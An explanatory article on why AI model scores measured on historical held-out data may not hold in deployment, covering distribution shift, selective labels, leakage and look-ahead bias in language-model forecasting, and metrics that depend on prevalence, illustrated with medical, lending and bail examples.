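# Whether AI test scores based on historical data hold in real use

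## What a test score estimates and what it assumes

People who build AI models usually judge them on cases with recorded outcomes, such as past patients, old loans, labelled photographs or fixed software bugs. The developer runs the model on these cases, compares its answers with the recorded ones and reports a score, for example the share of answers that match. Researchers use such scores to compare methods, and hospitals, banks and public agencies consult them before buying a model. But buyers need to know how the model will do on its deployment population, meaning the people, cases or tasks it will be used on, which are not in the records.

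A system for reading thyroid ultrasound scans shows how much performance can differ between hospitals. It initially had a sensitivity of 92%, meaning it flagged 92 of every 100 diseased patients, about as many as human readers do. In different hospitals its sensitivity was 84%, below human level, so the share of diseased patients it missed doubled from 8% to 16%. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, which reports the case, attributes such drops to differences in patients, in how common a disease is, in data systems and in how staff work. The 92% may still have been a good estimate for the hospitals it came from.

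### The held-out test set

A model can score perfectly on its training cases by storing the answers, so developers set aside some of the data as a held-out test set, which they use only to score the finished model. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* summarizes the method as splitting the data, doing anything you like with the training part, and ranking the models on the rest.

The practice spread for financial as well as statistical reasons. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces it to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which funded much of early AI. Researchers had promised to solve translation or object recognition within months or years. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of a visual system. Researchers didn't keep these promises, the government cut funding,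 and DARPA's staff had no agreed way to tell whether anyone had made progress. In the late 1980s they adopted what is now called the common task framework. Everyone works on the same narrowly defined problem with the same public training data, and the organisers score every system on data its builders have not seen.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, give the credit to Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager. Wayne enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then called the National Bureau of Standards, to curate shared speech recordings, and graded the research programme by how well systems recognised them. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes sentences that Texas Instruments had recorded, about half for training and the rest for testing. Systems meant to understand any speaker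 were tested on 100 sentences, ten from each of ten people. Contractors were not to tune their systems by running the test sentences repeatedly, but they could reuse them to show the effect of a different grammar or algorithm. Pallett conceded that such extensive use "constitutes training on test material".

As well as using recordings, the organisers planned for three people to visit the contractors and read 30 sentences each into the same model of microphone. The machines recognised only three to five sentences interactively in the half hour allotted, so the visitors read the rest for later processing. Recorded data became the normal form of test, probably because live testing was so slow.

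### Empirical error and expected error

The score on a held-out test set is an average. For a model $f$ and $n$ test cases, the empirical error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the inputs of case $i$ (such as a scan), $y_i$ is the recorded outcome, and $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty for the gap between the model's answer and the recorded outcome. With the simplest loss, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the empirical error is the share of wrong answers.

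The quantity of interest is the expected error, the average loss over the whole population that the test cases came from:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(X),\, Y\big)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over random draws $(X, Y)$ of a case and its outcome. Observing $R(f)$ directly would require testing everyone, so the empirical error serves as an estimate. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the estimate: the test data are independent of the model, the cases are independent draws from one fixed population, and there are enough cases.

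Test data is no longer independent of the model if test cases leak into the training data. It also gradually loses its independence when developers repeatedly use the test score to decide which changes to keep. Barocas and colleagues quote a 1973 textbook that called this "training on the testing data", and note that researchers often run tens of thousands of evaluations on a popular test set. Later replications of the photograph benchmark ImageNet suggest that this reuse does less harm than textbooks warned, but it does weaken the theoretical guarantees. One remedy is to keep test data where no model developer can see it. NIST (2026) has announced a programme to do this, in which outside groups deposit original datasets and NIST runs the models on them in a sealed environment.

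Test items that look like independent draws often aren't. Pallett's 100 test sentences came from ten people, and if a system handles one person's accent poorly, it will probably fail on several of that person's ten sentences. A developer learns less about speakers in general from such a test than from 100 sentences by 100 people. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies the same point to language models, whose test questions often come in related groups, and compares the usual margin of error with one that accounts for the grouping.

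The assumption that all the data come from one fixed population causes most of the problems in real use. An early NIST collection of handwritten digits clearly violated it, because two thousand Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and five hundred high school students wrote the test digits. MNIST, which became one of the field's most famous benchmarks, mixed the two sources and drew both its training and test sets from the mixture. Its test score is therefore a sound estimate of error on the mixture, but it can't show how well a model trained on the employees' handwriting reads the students', which is closer to what a buyer would want to know.

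A random split draws the test data from the same collection as the training data. TIMIT, a speech dataset from the same DARPA effort, contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers. Most of the speakers were Texas Instruments employees, 70% were men, and 92% were white. A model's score on a held-out part of TIMIT therefore estimates its error on similar speakers.

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, go further and object to the idea that a fixed distribution lies behind social data. In their view, talk of a "true" distribution hides choices about whom to include and what to predict. They propose reasoning about actual populations instead, and show that classical learning theory needs almost no change to do so. Even readers who don't accept the whole argument can take its practical advice to specify the population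 when reporting an expected error, since the figure means little otherwise.

### What a larger sample cures

Statistical methods deal best with the third condition, enough cases. Suppose the thyroid system's 92% came from a test on $n$ diseased patients. The standard error of a proportion $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of $p$.

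| Diseased patients in the test | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 86.7% to 97.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 90.3% to 93.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 91.5% to 92.5% |

None of these intervals contains 84%. A confidence interval covers only sampling error, which is how much the score would vary between test sets drawn from the same population. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the gap between empirical and expected error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many cases halve the uncertainty. Testing more patients from the original hospitals still doesn't measure performance at the other hospitals. A larger test may even mislead more, because people tend to trust a narrow interval. By the same formula, a test on about 40 patients would have produced an interval wide enough to include 84%, but only by coincidence.

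Evaluators of language models face a milder version of the problem. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Generalized accuracy has wider intervals because the test questions are treated as a sample. NIST's staff analysed 22 leading language models and found that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even the wider interval applies only to questions similar to those in the benchmark, and a company's own questions may not be similar.

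### Three ways a population can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the population the test data came from and the population the model is used on. Researchers classify shifts by factoring the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$ and identifying which factor has changed, as *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) does.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs $p(x)$ changes, while the relation between input and outcome, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives the hypothetical example of a blood glucose monitor trained on data from younger obese men but used by older men who are not obese. Diabetes may be equally common in both groups, but their bodies differ. The average error can rise even though $p(y \mid x)$ has not changed, because the device is now used on more of the kinds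 of cases that were rare in its training data.

In prevalence shift (or label shift), the share of cases with the outcome, $p(y)$, changes, but the distribution of inputs among cases with a given outcome, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays taken in summer, when pneumonia is rare, and is then used on winter patients. Prevalence is the most obvious difference between hospitals, according to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*. A change in prevalence particularly harms calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, though simple linear models are easy to adjust. The same paper adds that what varies from place to place is the prevalence of a disease's causes. If winter pneumonia has different causes from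 summer pneumonia and looks different on X-rays, $p(x \mid y)$ changes too, and the shift no longer fits the definition of prevalence shift.

Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, which means the same input can have a different right answer. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drinks, which have different names in different regions of the United States. A translation system that has learned one region's usage will pick the wrong word in another.

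Whether a change counts as concept shift or covariate shift can depend on what the records contain. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model that predicts COVID-19 deaths and was trained on data from before the vaccine; after vaccination, it would badly overestimate the risk. If the inputs leave out vaccination status, patients with identical inputs now die less often, which is concept shift. If the inputs include it, vaccinated patients are a new kind of input, which is closer to covariate shift. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), an analyst cannot distinguish covariate shift from prevalence shift using data alone. For example, if a hospital sees more cloudy X-rays this month but has no confirmed diagnoses yet, it may have more pneumonia cases or just older patients.

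Real shifts also combine different kinds of change. At one US hospital, COVID-19 patients arrived with fevers that had nothing to do with bacterial sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Daily alerts from the hospital's sepsis algorithm rose by 43% while true cases declined, and the hospital had to switch it off. The link between fever and sepsis had changed, and so had the number of sepsis cases. All of this assumes that the old records are complete for the population they came from, but often they aren't, for instance when a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid (the problem of selective labels).

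### Five inferences from one score

A score can support different conclusions, and each needs its own assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a framework from psychological testing in which validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. They write this as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that the measurement of a set of models $F$, together with assumptions $A$, implies the inference $I$. They set out five inferences, which the thyroid system can illustrate.

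| Inference | What someone concludes about the thyroid system | Conditions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | It would find about 92% of diseased patients in the population behind the test | Test data independent of the model; independent draws from one population; enough cases |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other relevant datasets | Performance holds across related problems and populations; the score is informative about other metrics |
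| Conceptualization | It is good at reading thyroid scans | The test problem captures the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects success at it |
| Predictability | No model could do much better | Varied models and enough data; the records contain the relevant features |
| Decision | Doctors should act on its output in a certain way | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits; it is fair across groups; it has no harmful effects on the wider system |

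The inferences build on one another, so a single weak one can undermine the conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka define extrapolation as the inference from one benchmark to other benchmarks. A hospital that wants to buy the system has to treat its own patients as another benchmark, usually one for which nobody has yet collected the answers.

Conceptualization can fail even when the data are perfectly sampled. The ImageNet challenge, in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes, counted a prediction as correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses. A model whose five guesses for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer were "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" was counted as correct. A confidence interval cannot help determine whether this amounts to recognising images, because that depends on what the task means.

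Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss predictability using the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out. The data came from a survey that had followed 4,242 families for 15 years. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models reached 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept only the narrow claim that predictions from the data usually available will be poor. They don't conclude that life outcomes are unpredictable, because the data had 12,942 features and too few families to learn much from, and because later interviews with 40 of the children and their families found causes that the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong social network outside her immediate family. The contest also showed that sampling error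 affects rankings. When researchers resampled the test data, the winning model for grades changed in more than half of the draws.

An accurate test score is not enough to justify a decision. The thyroid system's 92% could be exactly right and still be a bad reason to cancel biopsies, if a missed case does far more harm than a needless procedure. Acting on a model's predictions can also make its test score unreliable. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts congestion on a network link from past data. Once operators use its predictions to reroute traffic, the congestion moves and the predictions no longer hold, because the new cases come from a different population than the test cases.

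Researchers who disagree about the value of test scores are often arguing about different inferences. Some claim that models keep the same ranking in a new population even when their scores change, which is an inference about extrapolation. Others focus on generalization and try to correct the score statistically so that old records can stand in for the deployment population. Critics who think the recorded labels or tasks are wrong dispute the conceptualization. Those who accept only evidence from the place of use focus mainly on the decision, because a model's effects there depend on local patients, staff and habits that no archive contains.

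## How past decisions and records shape test data

The formula for empirical error uses a list of recorded cases without accounting for how people compiled it, often for another purpose. Five historical factors affect the list: whom or what people chose to record, earlier decisions that left some outcomes unobserved, treatments that changed outcomes, earlier models that influenced staff, and the passage of time.

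Developers split the data into training and test sets after past decisions and record-keeping have shaped it. A random split tends to leave the same kinds of gaps and errors in both sets, so comparing them won't reveal these problems. A model can score as well on the test cases as on the training cases and still do badly on people whom the records leave out or misdescribe.

### Who gets into the records

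The builders of ImageNet, the photograph benchmark, started from a list of English nouns. As Barocas and colleagues describe, they entered the nouns into search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr, then paid about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to check whether each picture matched its noun. Although the workers were spread across the world, the pictures came from people who put photographs online and from pages that turned up in a search for an English word. A search for "groom", one of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet contest, will tend to find weddings photographed and captioned by English speakers, so a model's score on that class may show little about how well it recognizes grooms elsewhere.

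The 1,000 classes in the ImageNet benchmark partly reflect its builders' interests. Of these, 118 are dog breeds and only three are kinds of people (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). If every class has equal weight, dog breeds make up nearly 12% of the score. They were included because researchers at the time wanted to get better at telling many similar classes apart, but few buyers of an image model have the same need.

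Sometimes the people in the data decide what to record. In the Netflix Prize, a contest that began in 2006, teams used about 100 million film ratings to predict others. The data covered 480,189 subscribers and 17,770 films, so it held ratings for roughly 1.2% of the 8.5 billion or so possible pairs. Subscribers had also chosen to give the ratings in the secret test set. The contest therefore measured error on films people had decided to rate, whereas a recommendation system has to predict ratings for films they haven't chosen yet.

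### Outcomes that an earlier decision hid

In lending, a bank usually learns whether an applicant would repay only if a loan officer approves the loan. Suppose 10,000 people apply and loan officers approve 6,000, of whom 5% default. Suppose also that 20% of the 4,000 rejected applicants would have defaulted if the bank had lent to them. A crude model that predicts everyone will repay would be 95% accurate on the approved applicants but only 89% accurate on all applicants.

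| | Approved | Rejected | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Would default | 300 | 800 | 1,100 |
| Would repay | 5,700 | 3,200 | 8,900 |
| Accuracy of the model | 95% | 80% | 89% |

The bank knows the outcomes only for its 6,000 approved borrowers, and on them the model's accuracy is 95%. If the bank splits them at random into two groups of 3,000, about 5% default in each group and the model scores about 95% on both. Data on more approved borrowers would only make the bank more certain of the 95%. The bank doesn't know how many rejected applicants would have defaulted. Its repayment records are therefore compatible with any accuracy on all applicants from 57%, if every rejected applicant would have defaulted, to 97%, if none would have.

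Data has selective labels when past decisions determine which cases have a label, meaning a recorded outcome. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on such data estimates something different from what its users want to know. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but the model estimates whether an applicant will repay given that a loan officer already expected it. The same problem arises when doctors decide whom to test for a disease, because untested patients have no result.

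Loan officers may have used information that nobody wrote down, such as an awkward answer in an interview, so comparing approved and rejected applicants on paper doesn't make up for the missing repayment records of those who were rejected. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that borrowers also act on private information when they accept or decline the terms offered, which filters the repayment records a second time. Statistical corrections therefore depend on assumptions about the missing cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact results only by assuming that, among people with the same recorded details, selection was unrelated to the outcome, and that people of every kind had some chance of selection.

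Alexander D'Amour, a researcher at Google DeepMind, ran into this problem as a graduate student advising a microlending company. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025), he explains that the company could check a model only where it was stricter than the loan officers. If the officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment records showed which was right. If they had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment to check. The records also reveal only one kind of mistake by the officers. A bad loan costs the lender money and appears in its accounts, but the harm to the 3,200 people in the example who were rejected and would have repaid is not recorded.

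### What differences between judges can recover

US bail decisions also leave some outcomes unobserved. A judge decides whether to release or jail a defendant before trial, and only a released defendant can miss a court date or commit a new crime. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues coined the term "selective labels" in 2017. Both they and Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), found a partial way around the missing outcomes. It relies on courts often assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

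Suppose the lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and the strict judges release 80. The 90 defendants released by the lenient judges all have known outcomes. From these, the analyst uses the model to pick the ten with the highest predicted risk. Treating those ten as jailed leaves 80 released defendants, the same number as under the strict judges. If the model's 80 commit fewer crimes than the strict judges' 80, the model chose better whom to jail. The comparison works because the model only adds to the people the lenient judges jailed. D'Amour's lender could also check its model in this stricter direction.

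In a policy simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

The method can't assess defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail, so evaluating a policy that releases them means estimating their outcomes. The method also fails if some judges get systematically harder cases. Judges may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as violent crime and racial inequity, which Kleinberg and colleagues mention. The simulation also assumes that judges follow the algorithm, which they may not do in practice.

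Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, created the variation they needed with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool based on age and criminal history, in a random selection of hearings. The choice was between release without payment and cash bail. The judge could err by releasing someone who then misbehaved, which the records show, or by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved anyway, which they don't. Let $m$ be the share of all defendants who are released and misbehave, $b$ the share who get cash bail, and $\pi$ the unknown share who would misbehave if released. The total share of errors is then

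$$e = m + \big(b - (\pi - m)\big) = 2m + b - \pi$$

The part in large brackets is the share of defendants who got cash bail needlessly. Nobody can observe $\pi$, but randomisation makes it the same, apart from chance, in hearings with and without the tool. So $\pi$ drops out when the analyst subtracts one error rate from the other. The analyst can then tell whether the tool reduced errors, but not how many errors the judge made.

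In a trial of a pretrial risk tool, showing a judge the tool's recommendations didn't reduce the judge's errors. The tool on its own was worse than the judge at predicting who would miss court or commit a new violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have done neither. A large language model also did worse than the judge. The trial weakens any general claim that algorithms outperform judges, but it doesn't refute Kleinberg and colleagues, who studied a different algorithm on New York City cases.

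### Outcomes that treatment changed

Jailing a defendant can also put a misleading outcome in the record. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, studied 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of defendants denied bail failed to appear in court, typically because of something extreme such as escape or death. The others came to court because they were in jail, so their attendance doesn't show that they would have appeared if released.

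Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways of handling these cases. A developer can keep the recorded outcomes, assume that all the jailed defendants would have fled, drop those defendants, drop them and give more weight to released defendants who resemble them, or copy outcomes from the most similar released defendants. Each option depends on an assumption that nobody can verify, and the choice of option sometimes changed the predictions more than the choice of model did. For all three types of model tested, the version trained on the recorded outcomes scored highest on the cases with unreliable outcomes. The margins were small, but one would expect this result when the training and test data share a fault, because a model that reproduces the fault scores higher.

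Medical treatment can have the same effect. Suppose a hospital sends pneumonia patients who have asthma straight to intensive care, and they survive more often than other patients. A model trained on its records will rate asthma as a sign of low risk. The held-out patients had the same care, so the test will confirm the pattern. If the hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send home the people who survived because of intensive care. Decisions about life support can make a forecast come true: if doctors withdraw it because they expect no recovery, the patient's death goes into the record as if it confirmed their prediction. (Records can also measure the wrong thing, for example health costs instead of illness, which is the problem of proxy labels.)

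### Records steered by an earlier model

Once an organisation uses a model, the model influences the data that will be used to test its successor. Predictive policing is the standard example. Imagine two districts with equal crime, where old records list 60 offences in the north and 40 in the south. A model predicts more crime in the north, so the police patrol only there and record ten offences a month. After a year, the records list 180 offences in the north and still 40 in the south. All of that year's recorded offences were in the north, so the model would be right every time in a test on that year's records. Real police forces also receive reports from residents, which weakens this feedback loop, but residents don't report every kind of offence.

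How much a model affects the records depends on whether people follow it. In the Dane County trial, the judge agreed with the tool's recommendation in about 70% of hearings without seeing it and about 75% after seeing it, so a new model trained on those bail decisions would copy the old tool to a small extent. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a pilot where the tool had less influence, because caseworkers for the unemployed largely ignored its suggestions. But the paper also reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk assessment tools in pretrial decisions. After New Jersey adopted one in 2017, pretrial detention fell by 67%. Other reforms may have contributed, but either way, the mix of defendants released there has changed.

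Acting on a prediction can make it look wrong. If a model flags a student as likely to drop out and an adviser helps that student stay, a later test will count the warning as an error. Advising can have this effect. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points.

### Old data and answers from the future

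Researchers sometimes use the same test data for decades. The Adult dataset, a popular test for fairness methods, comes from the 1994 US census database. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Barocas and colleagues report that a standard model gets about 85% of all cases right, but 91% for Black people and nearly 93% for women. Almost all members of these groups in the data earned less than $50,000, so a model could score well on them by nearly always answering "less". Wages have risen since 1994, but randomly splitting the data into training and test sets can't show how this affects accuracy, because every row is equally old. It would help to use a dataset that covers a longer period and hold out the latest years for testing.

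Other tests include information from after the moment of prediction, a fault called leakage. In the Pennsylvania bail data, the status "forfeited" means that a defendant missed a hearing. A model given that field could use it to identify missed hearings, and it would score just as well on held-out cases because they contain the field too. Steging and Zbiegień removed that field and three others that courts fill in only after the bail decision. Leakage can be harder to spot, as when a sepsis alert relies on tests that doctors order because they already suspect sepsis.

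### Language models tested on past events

Researchers often test a language model's forecasting ability with a backtest, in which they choose a past date and ask the model to predict what happened next. The model's training data may already contain the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that training text often includes both news, such as a loan announcement, and later articles about how the company's share price reacted. A model can then "predict" a rise by repeating what those articles reported, an error known as look-ahead bias.

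The choice of questions can also give away answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. Anyone who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can infer from the question's inclusion that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not yet have been confirmed. In one published dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had this kind of flaw, and in another, at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

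Limiting a model's web search to old pages doesn't fully keep out later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous worldwide only with the pandemic. Even if the pages were that old, the algorithm that ranked them was newer. The training cutoffs that companies publish aren't a guarantee either, so Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a gap of a few months after the stated date.

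Researchers disagree about how much all this inflates scores, partly because they measure different things:

- *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve small models, each trained only on text from before the end of a given year between 2013 and 2024. In predicting share returns from headlines, models whose training covered the outcome period had an advantage of 26.4 basis points (about a quarter of a percentage point) per standard deviation. The models without that advantage still made useful predictions.
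- Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, adjusted five models to rely less on memorised outcomes when trading the shares of five very large companies. The worst-affected model's average backtest return fell by 67.1%. For the three larger models, returns in 2025, outside the period that the models could have memorised, changed little, which suggests that the adjustment removed memory and left most of the skill.
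- Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had exceeded 2%. Six of seven modern models did better than models that could not have seen the outcome. But when the modern models read central bank statements to help estimate current growth, any benefit from memory was too small to detect.

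The last result doesn't show that memory is harmless, because the benefit was only a few percent of the forecast error and, with 50 quarters of data, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 9% to 13%. Arunkumar and colleagues also found that random guessing is a poor baseline. Some models that could not have seen most of the outcomes reached an AUROC of up to 0.64. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. These models beat guessing because their general predictions happened to match which eras had strong growth.

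Researchers usually check for leakage by seeing whether a model's scores drop on events after its training cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions whose answers came after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorised an answer, yet the check indicated leakage in four of them. A model legitimately has more information about the months around its cutoff than about later ones, so its forecasts are worse for later events even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone cannot distinguish leakage from this normal decline, however many questions a researcher asks.

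Zhang and Stadie show why a little leakage matters. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Suppose a forecast made without leaked information gives 60% to an event that then happens, for a penalty of $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the penalty falls by three quarters, to $0.2^2 = 0.04$. To check their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's set. The copy trained with the outcomes scored better on questions about them, and its advantage grew with the number of documents per question.

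The surest way to avoid leakage is to ask models about events that haven't happened yet, but the answers can take months or years to arrive. ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, keeps an archive of predictions that models made before the answers existed. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest with archived forecasts from older OpenAI models and found a sudden drop in its relative performance at its December 2025 cutoff, as would be expected from leakage. A comparison without the archive had found no significant drop for GPT-5.5 or three other leading models, but it could have missed smaller leaks.

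## What standard metrics miss when the population changes

Even with complete records and no leakage, a model's good score on one hospital's held-out test set can mislead a second hospital, because several standard metrics depend on how common the disease is as well as on the model. Other metrics stay the same when prevalence changes, but they don't show whether the chosen threshold still works or whether the predicted probabilities are still right.

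### The standard metrics

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the metrics with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. Guidelines often recommend a decision threshold of 10%, meaning that women with an estimated probability of 10% or more have more extensive surgery. At this threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the women with cancer and missed 20. It also flagged 164 of the 460 women with benign tumours and cleared the other 296.

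| Metric | Meaning | ADNEX | Changes if only prevalence changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all women classified correctly | 79% | Yes |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of women with cancer whom the model flags | 95% | No |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom the model clears | 64% | No |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | Share of flagged women who have cancer | 72% | Yes |
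| AUROC | Chance that a random woman with cancer scores higher than a random woman without | 0.91 | No |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | Precision averaged over all levels of recall | 0.89 | Yes |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | 23% more cancers than predicted | Yes |

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the model is right among patients who have the outcome and among those who don't, but a doctor doesn't know which group a flagged patient belongs to. Positive predictive value is closer to what the doctor needs because it is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. However, it depends on prevalence, so a value from one clinic can't be applied to another with a different prevalence.

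The "no" entries apply when only prevalence changes. If the thyroid system used the same threshold in every hospital, something other than prevalence must have caused its drop in sensitivity.

### One test at two prevalences

Suppose a test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A developer tries it on 1,000 people, half of whom are ill, and a clinic then uses it on 1,000 people, 2% of whom are ill.

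| | Half are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 500 | 20 |
| True alarms | 400 | 16 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 89% | 14% |
| Accuracy of a model that always says "no" | 50% | 98% |

At the clinic the test is more accurate, yet most of its alarms are wrong. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and prevalence $\pi$,

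$$\text{accuracy} = s\,\pi + c\,(1-\pi)$$

As the disease gets rarer, accuracy moves towards the specificity, which here is the higher of the two. The positive predictive value (PPV) is easiest to follow in odds:

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{s}{1-c}$$

For this test the last fraction is $0.8/0.1 = 8$, so an alarm multiplies the odds of illness by eight. In the developer's sample the odds rise from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89%. At the clinic they rise from 1:49 to 8:49, a probability of 14%.

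A buyer who looked only at accuracy would prefer the model that always predicts "no" and finds no cases. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) warns that comparing accuracy across samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful. Accuracy also counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 85% in both columns, but it does not show the 98 false alarms.

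A recent contest, RARE25, produced the same effect with real images. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes how eleven teams built models to find early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The organisers set each model's threshold so that it caught 90% of the abnormal images, then measured its positive predictive value. On the full test set, where about 12% of the images were abnormal, the best team reached 32%. When the organisers resampled the images to include 100 normal ones for each abnormal one, the ratio they expect in routine surveillance, the figure fell to 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for every true one. The odds formula gives 3.3%. The model was no worse at telling the images apart, since they came from the same pool.

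Another team in the contest had measured 97.25% accuracy on its own held-out images. About 5% of the team's images were abnormal, so always answering "normal" would have scored about 95%. With the threshold set to catch 90% of abnormal images, 8.9% of the images the model flagged were abnormal.

### How a threshold fails while AUROC stays constant

The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model's scores can shift a great deal between two datasets while the AUROC stays the same, as Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*.

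In a hypothetical example, a model scores ten patients at the developer's hospital. The five ill patients score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five healthy ones score 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The ill patient has the higher score in 23 of the 25 ill-healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. A threshold of 0.55 catches four of the five ill patients with no false alarms. At a second hospital, ten similar patients go through a different scanner and every score comes out half as high. The AUROC is still 0.92, but the highest score is now 0.45, so the model never raises an alarm.

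Halving the threshold would solve the problem, but the second hospital would usually need confirmed diagnoses to know that the scores had halved. A retrospective study can hide this difficulty if the researchers pick the best threshold after seeing the test outcomes, because staff in real use have to set the threshold before they know the outcomes.

Roberts and colleagues suggest applying the same thresholds to the validation data (used to tune the model) and the test data, and reporting how much sensitivity and specificity change. They also suggest checking what happens when the scores become slightly noisier, since many patients' scores may be close to the threshold. Both checks use only scores and outcomes the researchers already have. Their criticism applies equally to the precision-recall curve.

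### How calibration drifts

The data used to build ADNEX came from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the 894 women in the later test joined between 2015 and 2019. The model still ranked these women well by risk, with an AUROC of 0.91. But it underestimated the risk across nearly the whole range. Its probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, while 434 women had cancer.

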